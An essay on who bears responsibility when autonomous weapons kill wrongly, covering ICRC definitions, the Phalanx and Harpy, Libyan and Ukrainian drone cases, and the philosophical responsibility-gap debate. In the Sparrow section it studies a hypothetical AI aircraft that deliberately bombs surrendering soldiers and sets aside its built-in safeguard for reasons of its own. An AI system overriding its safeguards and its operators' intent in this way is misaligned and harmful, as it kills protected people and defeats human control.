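# Responsibility for Harm Done by Combat Robots, and the Case for Fail-Safe Design

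## What a combat robot decides for itself, and why its actions are hard to predict

A combat robot is a machine that carries a weapon on the battlefield with no soldier aboard. A human operator steers most of these machines from a distance and chooses every target. In a smaller group, a soldier switches the machine on, and its sensors and software then find the targets and start the attack. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980 to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner. In the 2020s, reports of machines that hunt for targets on land came from Libya and then from Ukraine.

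When a soldier shoots a civilian, someone chose to fire at that person, but when a combat robot does it, the people who designed it, bought it and switched it on can each say that they did not choose the target. How far this excuses them depends on how much the robot decided without them and how much of its behaviour they could have foreseen.

### Robots, autonomy and autonomous weapons

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot by this definition, because a child controls everything it does. The Predator, an American drone with a crew on the ground, is a robot to the extent that it handles some tasks itself, such as navigation. The study defines autonomy as a machine's capacity to operate in the real world without external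 control, once someone has activated it, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". The last qualification matters because a drone may fly itself for hours while a person chooses what it attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It calls selecting and attacking targets the weapon's critical functions. Selecting a target covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. A person still activates the weapon, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

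The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Most autonomous weapons in service in 2019 ran on simple rules, and an anti-personnel landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, is a similar but cruder device. Saying that an autonomous weapon "decides" is shorthand. Its software compares sensor readings with a target profile, which is a stored description such as a type of radar signal, a range of speeds or a shape in a camera image, and the weapon attacks when the two match.

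Remote-controlled weapons and fire-and-forget missiles fall outside the definition. A person operating a weapon by remote control picks the target and the moment of firing, however far away they are. A fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin anti-tank missile steers itself after launch, but the gunner has first locked its seeker onto one particular vehicle. The ICRC makes the same distinction. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a general type of target, and the specific target, time and place depend on what the weapon encounters, whereas users of other weapons choose all three at launch or activation.

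### The Phalanx gun and the Harpy

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, which the US Navy mounts on its ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the radar searches the sky and sea around the ship, and a computer determines from an object's speed and heading whether it is a threat. If so, the gun opens fire and corrects its aim by tracking its own rounds. The crew decides when to turn this mode on and can turn it off, but does not choose what the gun shoots at while the mode is on.

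The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area until it detects emissions from an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Its users choose where to send it and which radar signals it should respond to, but they do not know which radar it will find, when, or who will be standing nearby. Unlike the gun on the ship, which reacts to things that come towards it in surroundings its crew can watch, the Harpy may search for hours over ground its users may not be able to see.

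A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Only 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the attack to a human operator. Nearly all of the autonomous weapons had a person watching in real time, and armed forces set tight limits in advance on where, for how long and against what the weapons could act. They fired at objects and vehicles, mostly at sea or around bases and usually for short periods, and most of them could not move about. These limits made the weapons tolerable, and a machine that roams over a populated area operates without them.

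### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the unpredictability arises because an autonomous weapon responds to triggers in its surroundings. Its makers prepare it for the situations they have thought of, but a town in wartime will produce others, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin, a family driving a captured army truck, or smoke where the test range had clear air. The ICRC stresses that a system that behaves predictably in one environment can stop doing so in another, or in the same one after it changes. Air and deep water are comparatively empty, which is one reason engineers built reliable autopilots for aircraft long before anything similar for cars. Even a weapon that follows fixed and fully published rules has this problem, because nobody has a complete description of the situations it will face.

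Machine learning makes a robot's actions harder to predict because engineers don write the program's rules themselves, as they did for older weapons. They supply examples, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it sorts the examples well. Developers train self-targeting drones on thousands of images of categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They can measure how often the finished program sorts test images correctly, but they generally cannot tell what it learned. If most of the trucks in the training images stood on muddy tracks, the program may use the mud to identify a truck, and engineers could not discover this by reading the code. Most civilian systems stop learning before they go into use. Some continue afterwards, so the program in the field is no longer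 quite the one that the engineers tested.

The ICRC distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which the machine works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing what will result from using it in a given place. Someone who launches a rule-based weapon such as the Harpy knows how it works but not what will result. With learned software, the user may know neither.

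An enemy can also make a combat robot's actions harder to predict by deliberately deceiving it. Researchers have shown that a few small stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system of the sort used in self-driving cars mistake it for a speed limit sign. Few people try such things on city streets, but in war, users have to assume that the other side tries constantly. Bad weather may also confuse a weapon, but an enemy can study the weapon and adapt. An enemy who works out the target profile can avoid matching it or can reproduce it, for instance by setting up a cheap radar transmitter next to a building that the attacker would never want to hit.

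The remaining source of unpredictability is interaction with other machines. In February 1991, off the coast of Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri came under missile attack and released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on an escort ship, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It treated the chaff as a target and fired, and several rounds struck the Missouri. The chaff worked and the gun did roughly what it was designed to do, but the combination was dangerous. Engineers can list the possible interactions between two devices in advance, but a swarm, a group of many robots that respond to one another, has far too many to list. The ICRC warns that swarms may show "emergent" behaviour that nobody designed into any single robot.

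### Unpredictable, random and unreliable

A weapon can be hard to predict without behaving randomly. A well-made landmine goes off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. It is reliable, meaning that it consistently does what its makers intended, but the person who buries it does not know whether a soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year. The same holds for a radar-hunting munition that never misses a signal. The ICRC uses both examples to distinguish reliability from predictability. It follows that an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not mean to attack, can happen without any malfunction.

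A weapon can be accurate on average and still be unpredictable in a particular attack. Suppose tests show that a drone chooses a legitimate target in 98 attacks out of 100, and that each attack carries the same independent 2% chance of error. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in *n* attacks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for a single attack and about 87% for a hundred. A commander who orders a hundred such attacks should expect two wrongful ones on average, but cannot know in advance which attacks they will be.

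Both assumptions make the machine look more reliable than it is. The 98% figure was measured under test conditions and may be much worse in a different town. The errors are also not independent when every drone runs the same program, since a scene that one copy misreads will tend to be misread by all of them. A hundred identical drones can therefore repeat one mistake a hundred times in an afternoon, whereas a hundred human gunners would make somewhat different mistakes.

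### The rules of war in outline

International humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish outlet Anews notes in an overview of the Geneva talks. States at those talks have yet to agree on binding rules specific to these weapons. Three requirements of international humanitarian law, all set out in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), come up often in arguments about combat robots.

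Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Destroying an inhabited apartment block to kill one lookout on its roof would plainly violate this rule. An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the actual result neither proves a breach by itself nor excuses a reckless attack. The rule of precautions requires people who plan or order an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check that the target is military, choose means that limit the harm, and call off the attack if they find that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

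Broad unpredictability makes each of these rules harder to apply. An officer who launches a loitering munition over a district for two hours has to estimate the civilian harm from an attack without knowing when or where it will happen. This is easy over open sea, but over a town the officer can estimate the harm only for the district as a whole. Unless the machine judges whether hitting a particular truck is worth the risk to people at a nearby bus stop, nobody does. The duty to call off an attack also assumes that someone is still able to do so.

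Soldiers sometimes kill civilians through honest and reasonable mistakes, and the law of war does not treat every such death as a violation. An unintended engagement by a robot is likewise not automatically a crime.

### What it takes to be responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about robots go wrong when they switch from one to another. Causal responsibility means only having caused an event, as when a storm is responsible for a shipwreck. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Legal responsibility means that a court or another authority may punish a person or make an organisation pay, and it can exist without moral fault. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. A combat robot that kills a bystander is plainly part of the cause of the death, but that does not settle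 whether anyone is to blame or legally liable.

Philosophers usually tie moral responsibility to two conditions, which go back to Aristotle's remark that we excuse what people do under compulsion or in ignorance. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over an outcome, and the knowledge condition requires that the person foresaw it or should have foreseen it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition and deserves no blame for the crash. But if a warning light had been on for a week, the driver meets both, because he or she should have foreseen the danger and could have left the car at home.

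The words "enough" and "should have" are open to dispute in the case of combat robots. An officer who activates one controls whether, where and for how long it flies, but not which object it attacks. In the example of the hundred drones, the officer foresees two wrongful attacks but cannot foresee either one in particular. People who think that foreseeing the risk is sufficient will hold the officer responsible, while those who think that blame for a death requires control over that death may hold nobody responsible. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does serious wrongful harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

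The responsibility discussed so far is for harm already done. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning a duty to prevent harm, such as an engineer's duty to make sure a bridge is safe before anyone crosses it. An institution can assign this duty to a named person in advance. People are often blamed for harm because they neglected a duty to prevent it. But an engineer who did everything the duty required may deserve no blame if the bridge falls, and still has a duty to find out why it fell before anyone builds another.

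### What is publicly known about autonomous attacks

As of 2019, according to the ICRC, no autonomous weapon in use attacked people directly without human authorisation. Some countries had sentry guns that picked out human targets along a border, but a person had to approve the shot.

The first widely discussed challenge to that statement came from Libya. In 2020 the forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo (2021) reported that drones pursued Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with rotors made by the Turkish company STM. The panel classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

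The panel's account of the campaign does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone, although some news coverage in 2021 called this the first such killing. The account lists the means of attack as remotely piloted combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, "and other loitering munitions", but does not attribute any particular strike to any one of them. It gives no date, place or victim for an attack by a Kargu-2 acting alone. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do without a data link, not whether anyone used it that way. The panel did find that Turkey had supplied the weapon in breach of the embargo. So the Kargu-2 was in Libya and may have chosen its own targets there, but it is still not known whether it did, or whether anyone died as a result.

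The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, nearly all of it from people with a stake in the war. Drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, but a feature called target lock has spread quickly. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, so the pilot marks a target on the camera image and the drone finishes the attack by itself if the link fails. VTC News describes a strike near the village of Borysivka in which a Ukrainian pilot marked a warehouse, flipped a switch to hand control of a Bumblebee drone to its software, and lost contact as the drone dived. The drone then hit the outer wall and exploded. Like other fire-and-forget weapons, this cheaper machine attacked a target that a person had chosen.

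In other accounts, it is less clear how much the machine decides for itself. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), which leaves unclear who picks the target when there is no pilot. In June 2025, Ukraine sent drones from hidden trucks against Russian air bases, and some of them lost their signal. Ukraine said that these drones then followed planned routes with the help of AI and that their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. People had chosen the air bases, and perhaps the aircraft too. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that humans were still largely in control of all systems on the battlefield. An expert quoted in UNN's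 *Without GPS and constant communication* also thought it too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, partly because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies are nonetheless testing machines that decide more for themselves. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that navigates by camera and selects its own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that also select their own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August 2026.

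The strongest public case so far is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. They pointed out that the drones in the attack had no antennas for an operator's signals and transmitted nothing. They also said that the small Nvidia computer on board was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

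Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A missing antenna does not show that a drone chose its target, since it could have been flying a fixed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code would be much better evidence, but the description of it comes from the Ukrainian side. The American reporters saw and photographed computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the computers in the photographs were its product, which identifies the hardware but does not show what it did. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said the strike was the first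 documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, if the findings hold up. The Insider leaves out that condition, which Rzeczpospolita includes.

Even if they do hold up, the machine may not have chosen the wrong victims. By the Ukrainian account, the drone failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded before it reached the tanks. The software may have selected the object its makers intended and then missed. People had also already decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city.

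## The argument that no one can be held responsible

If the Ukrainian account is right, whoever sent the drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for that choice, whatever the software did in the last seconds. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns harder cases, in which everyone involved took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible. Andreas Matthias (2004) made this argument about learning machines in general in *The responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* and concluded that armies should not use them.

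### Machines that keep learning in use

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in an operating manual. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, and so controls it and is responsible for the results. With a candle, common knowledge takes the place of the manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, which nobody expects, the manufacturer is responsible.

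Sometimes no one can be held responsible for a loss. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a twenty-minute delay in radio signals, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician or anyone else, and society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents.

Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and uses these records to avoid difficult ground. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no steering command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly coded, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered itself on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and an imagined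 version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

He denies that these machines are simply faulty products, and bases this on how engineers build them. A programmer who writes every instruction can find every error and is responsible for each one. But she cannot read what a neural network has learned, only test it from outside. A program that learns by trial and error while at work has to make mistakes in order to improve, so she must permit them. In genetic programming, software breeds and selects other software, so she does not write the code that finally runs. Mobile machines also act out of her sight, and his examples include the targeting systems of missiles. He says her role changes from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". The gap arises because nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to take responsibility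 for them.

The argument is strongest for machines that go on learning after delivery, since engineers can at least test a frozen program before it flies.

The argument also depends on what a person has to foresee. Matthias says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not guarantee that a given lift will not err, and so does not help assign responsibility. But if an officer knows that about two attacks in a hundred will go wrong, that knowledge is directly relevant to whether to launch a hundred drones. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though not for one particular delay. The difference between responsibility for a risky decision and responsibility for the individual harm matters much more when someone dies than when someone misses a meeting.

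Matthias did not think society could give up learning machines. Traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs, and requiring an expert to check every decision would often defeat the purpose of using them. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He therefore wanted moral practice and the law to change. An army considering a new weapon has more choice, since it can keep using weapons that people aim.

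### The argument about weapons

Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. His argument has five steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The people who designed and programmed a fully autonomous weapon cannot justly answer for the killings it decides on.
3. Nor can the commander who ordered its use.
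4. Nor can the machine.
5. Since there is no other candidate, using such a weapon is wrong.

He gives several reasons for the opening premise. He says that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues that rules such as distinction make sense only if they govern someone's conduct, and that if courts could not identify war criminals, the effect on how people fight would be disastrous. He accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically cause harm for which no one is responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. Some philosophers reject the premise, but the argument can also fail at the other steps.

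Sparrow calls an agent autonomous when its actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. A fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. This is much more than selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. A fully autonomous weapon would act on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it would revise its beliefs as it learned. Sparrow argues that the closer a weapon comes to this, the less anyone else can be held responsible for what it does, though he does not claim that such weapons exist.

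He also considers the obvious remedy of having a person approve every attack. He thinks it would work for a while, but that armies would come under pressure to abandon it because combat keeps getting faster and an enemy can cut the radio link. Ukraine's target-lock drones show the pressure created by losing the radio link, although a person still picks the target.

### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

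Sparrow's central example is an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The targeting works, the orders are clear, and the machine knows the situation and the likely consequences. It also has reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want to frighten onlookers, test its weapons or avenge other robots. None of these reasons justifies the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

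He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned because a malfunction would allow familiar answers about who is responsible. If the sensors had mistaken white flags for rifles, investigators would ask whether the engineers had tested them properly and whether the commander knew their limits. If the sensors had failed even though everyone had taken proper care, the deaths would be an accident, as when a bomb release jams. He needs a killing that is clearly wrongful and deliberate, but in which none of the people involved did the deliberating. The Phalanx gun that fired at chaff and hit the USS Missouri doesn't fit, because nothing in the gun represented the ship as something to avoid hitting.

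The stipulation, however, makes it harder to treat the engineers as innocent. Sparrow explains in a note that the aircraft need not have thoughts of revenge. An observer might describe the output of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors as the aircraft's reasons. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Sparrow adds that the example is not far-fetched, because designers might well program a weapon to preserve friendly forces, damage enemy morale and collect data on new munitions. But engineers who gave an armed aircraft those goals without an effective bar on killing prisoners would be plainly negligent. They would be blameless only if they had foreseen the danger and built in a sound safeguard, which the machine then set aside for reasons of its own.

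In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept much of the argument but stress that it covers few robots. It applies only to a robot sophisticated enough to choose its own ends and disobey its orders, yet unable to feel pleasure or pain. They thought it applied to no military robot then in existence, because the people who helped program or activate those robots could be held responsible for the robots' actions.

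### Why the programmer and the commander escape blame

Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are to blame, and gives two reasons why careful ones are not. First, the manufacturer may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who use it anyway take over the responsibility. Second, a weapon that learns may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

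The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. We excuse parents partly because their grown children can answer for themselves, which the robot supposedly cannot do. Combat robots, unlike children, are also built to kill. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) also challenges the claim about prediction, arguing that programmers still control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its broader behaviour.

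If the manufacturer has given a warning, the question becomes whether the commander is responsible. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill, intended or not. Sparrow concedes that the same reasoning may apply to any weapon that is autonomous only in the sense of being hard to predict. By that reasoning, the officer with the hundred drones is responsible for every wrongful attack they carry out.

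He does not extend this to fully autonomous weapons, because he thinks autonomy differs from unpredictability. If they were the same, armies would trust a weapon less the more autonomous it was, yet they want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably. He says an autonomous weapon is distinctive because it chooses its targets, so its orders influence its actions but do not determine them. The more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision the officer did not control, and he concludes that at some point this becomes unfair. He does not say where that point lies, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack something else remains somewhat mysterious.

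This reasoning separates autonomy from unpredictability, but it does not show that autonomy excuses the commander. For that, Sparrow relies on the principle that no one else is responsible for an agent's actions to the extent that they are its own. He calls this an oversimplification in a note, since other people can share responsibility by creating the circumstances in which the agent acts or by assisting it. A commander who arms an aircraft and sends it into battle does both, so one could still argue that commanders are responsible.

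### Whether a machine can be responsible

Sparrow looks for a reason to exclude the machine, even though most people would laugh at the idea of putting an aircraft on trial. He argues that holding someone morally responsible means thinking that blame or praise, and therefore punishment or reward, would be appropriate. So to hold the machine responsible, we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. A murderer who dies before the trial meets this condition because we can say what punishing him would have meant, even though he escapes punishment.

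Punishing a robot is difficult. Sparrow supposes that the army pays an intelligent robot wages, which it could dock for minor offences. It could also lock the robot up, send shocks through its damage sensors or, for a war crime, destroy it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he thinks none of them would be punishment unless the robot suffered. If punishment is retribution, the guilty deserve to suffer, and deterrence seems to require suffering too. He allows that punishment meant to reform offenders might not require it.

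The suffering must also be of a kind that moves us. A dead soldier's widow would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were short of oil or that it could no longer play chess online. Sparrow says that if we had really punished the robot and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we should feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it compensation. We do not feel this way when we scrap a machine by mistake.

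Champagne and Tonkens defend this test by pointing out that a person about to be whipped may get a mouth guard but not an anaesthetic, because feeling the pain is the point. They also address the objection that courts punish companies, which feel nothing. A fine works, they reply, by hurting the people who would have enjoyed the money, whereas a robot contains no one who stands to lose anything. Reprogramming the robot may prevent another atrocity, but no one will have answered for the one that happened. Giving robots the capacity to suffer would not refute Sparrow, because such robots could answer for themselves and his argument is not about them.

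The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that a robot might be open to punishment without feeling pain, provided the punishment led it to correct its errors. Human guilt works partly this way, since other people's blame leads us to revise how we see situations in which we chose badly. The article says a robot that makes mistakes needs an internal state with the same function, which it calls "machine guilt". Such punishment would fit the reforming kind that Sparrow left open. But developers already correct image-recognition software by feeding its errors back to it, and hardly anyone would call that punishing the software, nor would it do anything for the widow.

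Other philosophers set punishment aside and ask whether an agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose notion of control inspired the one Matthias uses, developed a well-known account of this kind. On this account, a robot would have to understand that a soldier's surrender is a reason not to shoot, weigh it against the reasons for shooting, and be able to hold its fire because of it. A rule that blocks the trigger whenever the camera detects a white flag would not be enough. Some versions of the account do not require consciousness.

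A drone that compares camera images with a stored profile fails this test as clearly as it fails the suffering test, so the premise about the machine holds on both accounts for weapons now in service. The accounts disagree about a future machine that understands moral reasons very well but feels nothing. Sparrow would say that such a machine cannot be responsible for what it does, but if responsiveness to moral reasons is enough, it can be, and there is no gap. How many machines could ever fall into the gap therefore depends on an unsettled question in ethics as well as on what engineers can build.

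Sparrow doubts that engineers will ever build a robot whose suffering moves us as a human being's does, but he points out that such a robot would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. Armies want robots so that their own soldiers do not die. A robot that could suffer like a human would itself be a soldier, and its destruction would matter as much as a human death. The army would still gain a fighter that reacts quickly and needs no radio link, but it would have to justify sending that fighter to be killed. This objection does not apply to a machine that reasons but feels nothing, since losing it might cost only money.

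### Two senses of autonomy

E-International Relations notes that a landmine can count as operationally autonomous in targeting, because nobody intervenes between the footstep and the explosion. A machine can be autonomous in this sense without having ends of its own, which moral autonomy requires. The argument that no one can be held responsible would be fallacious if it used "autonomous" in the moral sense to excuse the commander and in the operational sense to excuse the machine.

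If the argument uses the operational sense throughout, the machine is not to blame, just as a landmine is not, but there are no longer grounds for excusing the commander. The commander may not be able to predict what the weapon will do, but is in the same position as an artillery officer. If the argument uses the moral sense throughout, there is a better case for excusing the commander, because the machine made the decision to kill, but the machine then looks very much like an agent we could blame.

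Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, turns this into a dilemma. If the weapon is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from the unforeseeable failure of any other weapon. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, in which case switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong.

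*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017), the longer version of the objection, argues that it is incoherent to suppose a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Robillard thinks such weapons are not agents. He compares them to institutions, saying it makes no moral difference whether human decision procedures are run by software or by workers in an office building. He also fears that talk of a responsibility gap encourages designers and officers to stop asking whether they were at fault.

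A commenter on Robillard's post replied that a practical gap may remain. Some people program the weapon to learn and others program it to fire based on what it has learned, and the link between any one of them and a death may be too weak for anyone to apportion blame. That is a serious difficulty for investigators, but Sparrow makes a different claim, that no one would deserve the blame even if investigators knew everything.

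### Child soldiers and the region between tool and agent

Sparrow had already replied that it takes less autonomy to free a commander of responsibility than to make the one who acts responsible. His example is child soldiers, who make decisions in battle that their commanders do not control, but who do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. He adds that the commander is freed because the child might do something else, not because the child is unreliable. A child sent to assassinate someone may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He writes that when child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, no one was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible.

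He infers that there is a region between tools and full moral agents. Things below it have little or no autonomy, and if anyone is responsible for what they do, it is the person who put them there. Beings inside it have internal states that work as ends, so we can no longer attribute their actions to the people who set them going, but they are not developed enough to be fully responsible themselves. He admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. In 2007 he placed existing robots well below the lower boundary. He expected future robots to cross it, but found it hard to imagine any of them becoming full moral agents.

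The reply answers the charge of incoherence. Young children and people with advanced dementia make decisions without being fully responsible for them, and a single kind of autonomy that comes in degrees can explain this. Robillard himself says that responsibility would fall on a machine in proportion to its autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as strictly either an agent or a tool.

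It is much less clear that the region excuses the people who send such beings out. If someone lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground and it bites a child, the owner is to blame, even though the dog has wants of its own and the owner does not control which child it bites. The dog is guilty of nothing. Many people would likewise blame the commander of a child army for the killings as well as for recruiting the children. Sparrow could answer that his commander, unlike the dog's owner, had no good reason to expect an atrocity. But then the commander's lack of foresight excuses him, as it might with any weapon, and the machine's autonomy adds nothing to the excuse.

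The comparison with children also does not show that robots will enter the region. Children have desires and plans whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way. If a weapon's "reasons" are an observer's description of a calculation, the weapon may have nothing comparable.

Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect* (2016), puts weapons on a spectrum from landmines to human beings and says that questions about allocating responsibility arise at the upper end of the range between them. To avoid a dispute about what machine autonomy is, he adopts a working definition. An autonomous weapon can identify possible targets and choose among them without human oversight, and it is complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, there is some uncertainty about what it will attack "and why". He intends this definition to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx. A drone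 with learned image recognition could well qualify, since its users may be unable to say whether it identified a truck by its shape or by the mud. But their ignorance of how the software sorts images does not show that it has ends of its own. By the standard of the 2007 paper, such a drone would still belong in the same category as artillery.

Sparrow ends with a choice between two injustices. If no one answers for the deaths, armies wrong the people their weapons may kill, and if the commanding officer does, armies punish an officer for decisions he or she did not control. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior figure could willingly accept the responsibility in advance. A volunteer may be unnecessary, because punishing the commanding officer is unjust only if choosing to launch the weapon gives him or her too little control over what follows.

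## Whether commanders and designers are responsible after all

Sparrow argues that the commander is not responsible because orders given to an autonomous weapon influence what it attacks but don't determine it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and that the machine cannot be responsible. But he argues that the commander has relevant control because, by deciding whether to send the weapon, she controls the risk that it will kill the wrong people.

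### What a commander controls

Himmelreich uses a strict test of control. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if she gave it and would not happen if she didn't. Making the outcome more likely is not enough. Suppose she orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular hour, and it does. It would have done the same in slightly different weather, and the compound would not have been bombed without her order. She therefore controls the bombing, even though a machine carried it out.

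Now suppose she orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate target, without keeping radio contact. It bombs a column of trucks. If the trucks had been a little further down the road, it might have bombed something else or nothing, so the bombing of this column, which Himmelreich calls a particular outcome, fails the test. He says she still controls a more general "probabilistic outcome", which is that the weapon is in the region and may or may not bomb something. If she gives the order, some targets might be hit, and if she does not, none will be. He argues that control over the probabilistic outcome is enough to meet the control condition.

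He presents the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. On Fischer and Ravizza's weaker notion of control, the commander does seem to control the particular bombing. Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires control, because they think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend partly on luck. Others trace responsibility to an earlier choice, as when we blame a drunk driver for a crash, even though he could no longer steer, because he chose to drink. Himmelreich himself rejects the third claim and says the commander is responsible for taking the risk. On each of these views, the commander can be responsible for something.

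To show that responsibility for a risk can be serious, he imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

The killer, however, wants a death and is certain to cause one, whereas the commander hopes that no civilian will die, and possibly none will. Himmelreich answers with the case of a mountain rescue chief who orders an attempt to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The chief wanted both to live, but she still has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what she knew and what her role required of her.

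This reply leaves much of Sparrow's objection unanswered, because he wanted someone whom a court could justly punish, not just someone who has to explain a decision. A careful driver chooses to drive and knows that cars sometimes kill pedestrians, but if a child runs out from behind a van and is hit, the driver must answer questions and may still deserve no blame. Himmelreich accepts that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and he leaves open when a commander is blameworthy.

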